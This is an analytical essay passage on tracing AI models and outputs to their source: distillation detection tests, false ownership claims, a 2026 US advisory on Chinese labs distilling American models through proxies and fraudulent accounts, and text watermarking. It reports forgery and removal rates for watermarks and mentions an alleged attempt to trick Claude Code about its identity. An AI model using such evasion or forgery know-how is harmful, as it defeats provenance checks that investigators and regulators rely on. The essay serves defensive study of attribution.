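*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a suspect model's teacher, the model whose answers it learned from. The method compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself and measures how much more probable each possible teacher's answers have become to it. The researchers trained 24 student models and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models, and the method identified the right teacher for all 19. Without the earlier version, the suspect's raw probabilities were often useless, because some teachers' answers are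 easy for any model to predict.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, need only text. They replace each word in an answer with its part of speech and count short sequences, such as adjective, noun, verb. This gives each possible teacher a grammatical profile. The researchers then calculate how far the suspect's answers are from each profile:

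score = (suspect's average distance from the teacher − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

The subtraction matters because some teachers' outputs are similar in style to all the others'. The candidate with the lowest score is the likely teacher, but if the second-lowest score is too close, the test is inconclusive.

Rawat and colleagues assumed that the true teacher was on the list when they got their perfect result. Jang and colleagues also ran both methods with the true teacher removed, so the correct answer was "none of these".

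| Test | Right teacher, maths students | Right teacher, conversation students | Wrongly named a teacher, maths | Wrongly named a teacher, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The text-only method also traced 12 public models to DeepSeek-R1 after other developers had trained them further. But Jang and colleagues warn that more fine-tuning can hide an earlier teacher, so a negative result doesn't rule one out. Positive results also need caution, because a test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unrelated models would still flag none in a sample of 19 about 38 percent of the time.

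Even a correct match does not show how the suspect got the answers. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a classifier attributed two student models to OpenAI's GPT family although they had different base models, which suggests that a teacher's style carries over. But a company could acquire that style without querying GPT. Jang and colleagues mention that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, trained it partly on GPT-4o's answers. A model distilled from OLMo 2 might therefore inherit traces of GPT-4o. An investigator needs usage logs to find out who queried GPT.

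### False claims of ownership

The accuser may also be lying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) and *FIT-Print* (2025) examine developers who claim to own models that others built independently. The dishonest developer looks for inputs on which unrelated models tend to make the same mistake as its own model, then presents that shared mistake as its fingerprint. *FIT-Print* tried this attack on three ownership tests, and independent models then looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more similar.

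As one remedy, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* proposes that developers register their fingerprints with a third party on release, so that everyone can disregard unregistered claims. The training-order test needs a similar safeguard. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could rank passages by the probabilities a rival's model gives them and present that ranking as its own training order. A sealed record of the training order that predates the rival's model would prevent this.

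Registration alone does not prevent false claims, because someone can register a fingerprint that many unrelated models will match. To catch this, the registrar would also have to test each fingerprint on models of known origin. If false claims became common, developers would face accusations whether or not they had copied anything, and their punishment gap would shrink.

### Five copies among a thousand models

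An honest and fairly accurate test can still accuse mostly innocent developers if copying is rare. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 models, of which 5 are copies. The test detects 90 percent of copies and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of other models. It flags 4.5 copies on average, along with about 10 of the 995 innocent models:

P(copy | flagged) = 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.95) ≈ 31%

The false-alarm rate has a large effect on this figure.

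| False-alarm rate | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Probability that a flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 0.1 | 98% |

The training-order test can reach the bottom row of the table. The distillation tests may fall anywhere in the upper part, because 19 student models are too few to distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 5 percent one.

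Published accuracy figures can mislead when most of the tested models are derivatives. Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same random prompts, count how often they produce the same next word, and flag them as related if they agree more often than unrelated models do. Between 90 and 95 percent of the models they flagged were derivatives. But in the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so there were relatively few unrelated models to flag by mistake. If only 5 of 1,000 models were derivatives, a much larger share of the flags would be false. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models with similar training data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its actual descendant. Honest developers who use popular datasets may therefore face more false alarms than others.

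If the defender punished every flagged model in the first example, a copier's risk of punishment would be 89 percentage points higher than an honest developer's. But a flagged model in that example is only 31 percent likely to be a copy, so a defender who required a 70 percent probability would punish nobody, and copiers would face no added risk. Copying could then spread until about 25 models in 1,000 were copies, when a flagged model would be 70 percent likely to be a copy and the defender would start punishing.

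A second test would help. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, a model that failed both would be a copy 98 percent of the time. Two tests of stylistic similarity would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining a style test with usage logs should work better.

### The September 2026 advisory

The joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models relies heavily on usage evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI officials allege that the companies made millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

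For each company, the agencies list the American models it allegedly used. They say, for example, that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Some of the dates do not fit as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had come out in January. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

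The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory also describes fraudulent accounts, single accounts used from many internet addresses, and prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

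Several of the alleged routes hide the real user. A "transfer station" is a proxy that holds accounts with American developers and forwards its customers' requests, so the developer's log shows the proxy instead of the customer. Other services that resell access to many models automatically remove identifying data. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one.

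Developers had made similar accusations in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy group SCSP, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
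|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP cautions that these are the provider's allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods. They still suggest why single accounts are hard to catch. Anthropic attributed Alibaba's exchanges to almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about 45 days. That averages roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy honest customer could easily match. A developer has to connect the accounts before the pattern stands out, which is why the agencies recommend that companies pool their records.

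The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work.

The advisory warns but imposes no penalty. In April, a White House memo had accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* lists plans to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices, which are closer to denial than to punishment. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios,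 the White House official behind the memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves.

The agencies also suggest that developers sanction suspected distillers by subtly worsening the answers they give them. This requires few resources and no court. But The Next Web notes that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer would unknowingly receive worse answers. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures, so they might notice the change before innocent customers do.

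### Naming six companies at once

Whether the accusation deters any of the six depends on what each would gain by stopping. Suppose investigators can prove distillation against 60 percent of the labs that do it and never against a lab that does not. If Washington punishes only the labs with proof against them, stopping lowers each lab's chance of punishment from 60 percent to zero.

Now suppose it punishes all six labs whenever it can prove a case against any one of them. A lab that stops while the other five continue is still punished 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent if it continues. That 0.6-point difference gives it almost no reason to stop. The chip restrictions that followed in November have a similar weakness as a penalty for distillation, because they apply to Chinese companies whether or not those companies have distilled anything.

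The separate list of models for each company is therefore more useful for deterrence than the joint headline, since it suggests that the agencies can tell the companies apart. Scale matters too, because companies that expect the same penalty regardless of how much they distill gain nothing by distilling less. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected about 190 times as many exchanges from Claude as DeepSeek did.

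Proof that one of the six labs ran a campaign does not clear the others, because each could have run its own. In Baliga and colleagues' model, however, each violation has only one culprit. The model applies better to a batch of proxy traffic that investigators cannot trace. If they assume the traffic came from one of the six, a seventh lab using the same transfer stations has less reason to fear being blamed.

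### Models that keep no record of their users

A developer that hosts its own model can log the account, payment details, internet address, prompts and answers for every request. If someone uses the model to plan a cyberattack, investigators may be able to trace the attack to a customer. An open-weight model running on a private computer sends its developer nothing, which Zhu and colleagues note makes such models hard to monitor or moderate.

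Text can provide some evidence instead. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether a piece of writing came from a particular model or its descendants. One version of their test needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer must retrain part of its model several times. A version that takes less computation needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a phishing email contains. Even a conclusive match would identify only the model, not the person who ran it.

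*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. Both choices make it harder to trace an attacker through a developer's logs. But logging may not be why attackers made them, since open models are also cheap and an attacker can remove their safeguards.

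A clean account will become weaker evidence of innocence if attackers move away from hosted models, just as a Hopper trace does once labs learn to disguise their use of Blackwell chips.

### Which errors these tools reduce

Lineage tests mainly reduce missed violations, because a developer may otherwise never learn that a rival's product contains its model. Lineage tests with exact p-values also keep false alarms rare, as long as an independent party holds the fingerprint or training order. Distillation tests reduce missed violations too, but they may wrongly flag a company whose model picked up another model's style indirectly.

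Usage logs reduce misidentification when customers use their own names. When a customer connects through a proxy, the log may point to the wrong party, and the developer has to choose between blocking a reseller with many honest customers and letting a distiller continue. Logs reduce none of the three errors when open models run on private machines.

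## Watermarks in AI outputs

Often an investigator has only the output to examine, such as a phishing email, a fake news story or a picture. Usage logs are little help if the investigator does not know which company's logs to search. A watermark can indicate which company that is. It is present throughout a model's ordinary output, unlike a planted fingerprint, which appears only in the answers to certain prompts.

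### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens would usually fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark, a secret key influences it.

In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the key and the preceding text divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software makes every green token slightly more likely. Anyone who has the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a passage. The detector then compares the count with chance:

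z = (g − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. Suppose γ is 1/2 and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Chance would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so 130 is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Unmarked text would score that high in roughly one of every 90,000 passages.

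That figure uses a bell-curve approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores also produce more false alarms in practice than in theory. Repetition is one likely reason, since a recurring phrase repeats the same green tokens and the formula counts them as new evidence each time.

Longer passages give much stronger evidence. If 65 percent of the tokens are green, a 100-token passage has a z-score of 3, which would occur by chance in about one in 740 passages. A 400-token passage with the same percentage has a z-score of 6, which would occur by chance in about one in a billion.

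Gemini and Claude use a different method, SynthID-Text, which can leave the probability of each token unchanged and use the key only to replace the random number that selects the token. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces the method to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the model draws several candidate tokens, the key gives each one a score, and a knockout tournament that favours high scores picks one. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them over the passage.

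Neither method works where there is no real choice of next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". Computer code is similarly constrained. When Nemecek and colleagues had two open-weight models write programs with and without SynthID-Text, 25 to 31 percent of the samples were identical character for character, and detection was barely better than guessing.

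### Images and signed records

An image contains so many pixels that a developer can hide a pattern in tiny changes of colour or brightness. A signed record of origin does not change the picture. Under an industry standard called C2PA, software attaches a record to the file identifying the tool that made or processed it, and signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can check the signature, and nobody can fake it without the signing key, so a valid record is strong evidence of origin. However, a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the record, so an investigator can infer very little from its absence.

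OpenAI has added such records to images since 2024. In May 2026 it began combining them with invisible watermarks, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

### Provider or user

A Claude watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could add an AI signature to a human-written press release by having Claude translate it or tidy it up. Where such use is allowed, the watermark correctly shows Claude's involvement, but no one has broken a rule.

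Knowing the provider may be enough if the defender wants to deter that provider, but deterring a user also requires finding out who the user is. A phishing email with Claude's mark could have come from any Claude customer, so the mark alone adds almost nothing to a customer's punishment gap. Investigators can still use the mark to work out which company to ask, and that company's logs may lead to an account.

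A provider could identify users directly by giving each customer a separate key or by encoding a short message, such as an account number, in the choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can show whether a provider assigns keys this way, so users can only rely on Anthropic's statement that it does not.

Separate keys would also create more opportunities for false matches. Suppose a provider checked the 200-token passage above against the keys of a million customers and accepted any match with at most a 1 in 90,000 probability of occurring by chance. About 11 innocent customers would match. To keep the risk of any false match near 1 percent, the provider would have to lower the threshold to 1 in 100 million for each key, which corresponds to about 5.6 standard deviations. With 65 percent of tokens green, the passage would have to be about 350 tokens long to meet that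 threshold.

### Detection after editing, paraphrase and translation

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that in the company's own tests, a detector set to allow 1 percent false alarms found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token passages. When a quarter of the words had changed, the detector found the watermark in only 17 percent.

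Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text at the same false-alarm rate. They detected the watermark in 39 percent of 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. This does not establish that OpenAI's watermark is better, because the models and texts differed and Nemecek's team used a simpler detector than one Google supplies.

Paraphrasing similarly weakens other watermark designs. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark on two open-weight models and had a third model reword their output. Detection fell to 34.9 percent for one model and 57.0 percent for the other, while the false positive rate on paraphrased text was at most 1.1 percent.

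Translation usually does more damage to a watermark, because it replaces every word. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that watermarks of this family do not survive it. Watermarks based on meaning may do better. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that one such design outperformed competing methods after translation into German and French. After paraphrasing, the ranking depended on whether the researchers set the false-alarm rate using human writing or unmarked AI text.

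Translation can also replace one watermark with another. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. If another company's model wrote the original, the translation would still point to Claude, even though nobody had forged anything.

OpenAI's figures show how much a violator can gain by editing watermarked text. If a defender punishes everyone whose text sets off the detector, someone who submits a raw 200-token answer faces an 80 percent chance of punishment, compared with 1 percent for someone who wrote the text unaided, a gap of 79 percentage points. If editing cuts detection to 17 percent, the gap falls to 16 points. The Next Web (2026) observed that the watermark catches honest users and misses deliberate evaders. It would still deter people who do not know about it, or who find rewriting nearly as much trouble as writing.

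### Forgery

Forging a watermark means putting a provider's mark on text that the provider's model did not write. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) measured both forgery and removal. The ranges in the table cover two models, and "signal lost" is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that disappears after the most damaging edit. The detector was set to allow 5 percent false alarms. When a forger who had learned nothing about the watermark favoured words at random, about 5 percent of the texts passed as SynthID-Text. The rate reached 15 percent for designs based on grammar or meaning, and 43 percent for a design that always uses the same green list.

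| What the key's preference depends on | Signal lost | Forged texts accepted | Accepted texts from a model trained on marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several preceding words (SynthID-Text) | 66–68% | 6–9% | 5–9% |
| Grammar of the previous sentence (KeyedLex) | 53–60% | 33–56% | 22–56% |
| The preceding word | 37–41% | 90–94% | 57–83% |
| Meaning of the preceding text | 22–25% | 87–94% | 87–94% |
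| Nothing (one fixed list) | 15–18% | 100% | 97–100% |

Watermarks that survive editing are easy to forge because their preference for certain words stays the same from passage to passage, which makes it easier to learn. A preference that depends on the exact words of the text is harder to forge, but it changes when somebody edits them, so the watermark is easy to erase. Carmona and colleagues present their own design, KeyedLex, as the best compromise, although forgers still succeeded against it a third to a half of the time. They also tested SynthID-Text, but only as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public.

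Low forgery rates may not last, since they reflect only the forgery methods researchers have tried. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62 percent success rate against a different watermark, compared with 6 percent for an earlier method.

A forger can also insert something harmful into genuine marked text. *DualGuard* (2025) describes how this attack exploits a watermark's resistance to editing, and proposes a second hidden signal to detect and trace the change. Part of the problem is how unforgeability is defined. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) calls a watermark unforgeable if an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing text that the model did not write but that passes the detector. Taken literally, this definition rules out any watermark that survives editing, because the model did not write the edited version, which still passes.

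Digital signatures are a stricter alternative. *TANGO* (2026) lists schemes that embed one in the text itself. Nemecek and colleagues note that some designs let anyone verify the mark with a public key but not forge it.

In the deterrence model, forged watermarks add misidentification. Suppose a regulator fines a provider when it is at least 70 percent sure that the provider's model wrote a piece of illegal propaganda. It finds 30 pieces with provider A's genuine mark. If forgers add 12 pieces with a copy of that mark, A is responsible for 30 of 42, or 71 percent, and the regulator still fines A. With one more forgery, the share falls just below 70 percent, and the regulator does not fine A even for the 30 genuine pieces. As with false-flag cyberattacks, a forger draws the least suspicion by copying a provider whose genuine marks are already common.

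### Open-weight models and inherited marks

Most watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave that software out. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, proposes a first way around this, which is to alter the weights themselves. The paper proves that the mark is hard to remove under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows.

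A mark can also enter a model's weights through training, so that a model trained on marked text starts to produce the mark itself. Researchers call this radioactivity. The effect depends strongly on the mark's design, as the last column of the table shows. After training on 10,000 marked texts, a model reproduced the fixed-list mark almost every time but hardly ever reproduced SynthID-Text's mark.

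A teacher model's watermark in a rival model's output would be evidence of copying through distillation. Even a weak trace could be useful if investigators can query the suspect model many times. For one of Carmona and colleagues' two models, 9 percent of 600 texts passed as SynthID-Text watermarked. That is about 54 texts, where chance would give 30, a difference of some 4.5 standard deviations. The other model showed no trace. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed partly to protect against distillation, and reports that it is easier to detect than SynthID-Text.

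The watermark designs that best reveal distillation are also the easiest to forge. When a student model inherits its teacher's watermark, investigators can mistake the student's text for the teacher's. *DITTO* (2025) warns that an attacker could cause this deliberately.

Watermarks cannot settle the older accusations that Chinese companies trained models on Claude's output. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text, so any Claude output used to train it probably carried no watermark.

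### Marking duties in the EU, China and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form machines can read. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

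About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters discussed with providers how short a text can be before marking harms its quality, and settled on 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many scam messages are shorter than that.

CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, reports that California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty. The act requires large providers to embed disclosures of origin in images, video and audio and to offer detection tools, but it does not cover text, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels.

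Providers have interpreted the EU duty differently. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while business customers who build on its models could choose whether to turn on the watermark. Neither company has opened its text detector to the public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, journalists and researchers among those who may apply to use the company's detector.

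A regulator that requires watermarks has to detect when a provider fails to add them. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes an attempt to find Claude's watermark without the key, using only prompts and answers. The auditors found a shift in Claude's choices, and when Anthropic later added watermarks to related models, a shift of the same size appeared in one of them. This was evidence of a watermark but not proof. The auditors also showed, on an open model, that a small software change could hide a working watermark from every test that relied on the prompt. Outside testing could therefore lead a regulator to accuse a compliant provider.

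*Watermarking* (2026) proposes that auditors with access to a detector set separate limits for falsely attributing a text to a provider and for falsely clearing a provider. The European Commission (2026) lists resistance to forgery as a criterion for a reliable mark, so a provider should not pass just because its watermark is easy to detect.

### If nearly every lawful provider marks its output

Because many models leave no watermark, the absence of one is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a university forbids AI-written essays, but 300 of 1,000 are AI-written. The table uses OpenAI's detection rates of 80 percent for unedited text and 17 percent for edited text, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

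| Situation | Flagged essays that are AI-written | Unflagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Half the AI-written essays come from models that leave no mark | 95% | 20% |
| All come from models that leave a mark | 97% | 8% |
| All come from models that leave a mark, but students edit them | 88% | 26% |

An essay the university knows nothing about has a 30 percent chance of being AI-written. In the first row, a clean result lowers this only to 20 percent. With universal marking, a clean result lowers it to 8 percent, but only if students don't edit the text. A university that relied on the 8 percent figure while students were editing would trust too many essays, just as a government would trust too many labs if it still treated a Hopper trace as a sign of innocence.

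More watermarks also mean more detectors. Nemecek and colleagues point out that each provider uses its own scheme and keys, with no shared way to check a text. If 50 providers each ran a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would set off at least one detector 39 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 4 standard deviations would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. But in the green-list example, with 65 percent of tokens green, it would also reduce the detection rate for watermarked texts of 200 tokens from 98 to 60 percent.

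If all AI services marked their output, suspicion would also fall on open-weight models whenever a text had no detectable mark but other evidence showed that it was AI-written. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI-written scam messages come from marked services and 20 from open models that leave no mark. If the detector finds 80 percent of the marks, 36 messages appear unmarked, and 56 percent of those come from open models. If the scammers edit their messages and detection falls to 17 percent, about 86 appear unmarked, and only 23 percent of those come from open models. A defender who blamed open models for every unmarked message would then usually be wrong, and scammers who use marked services would have less to fear.
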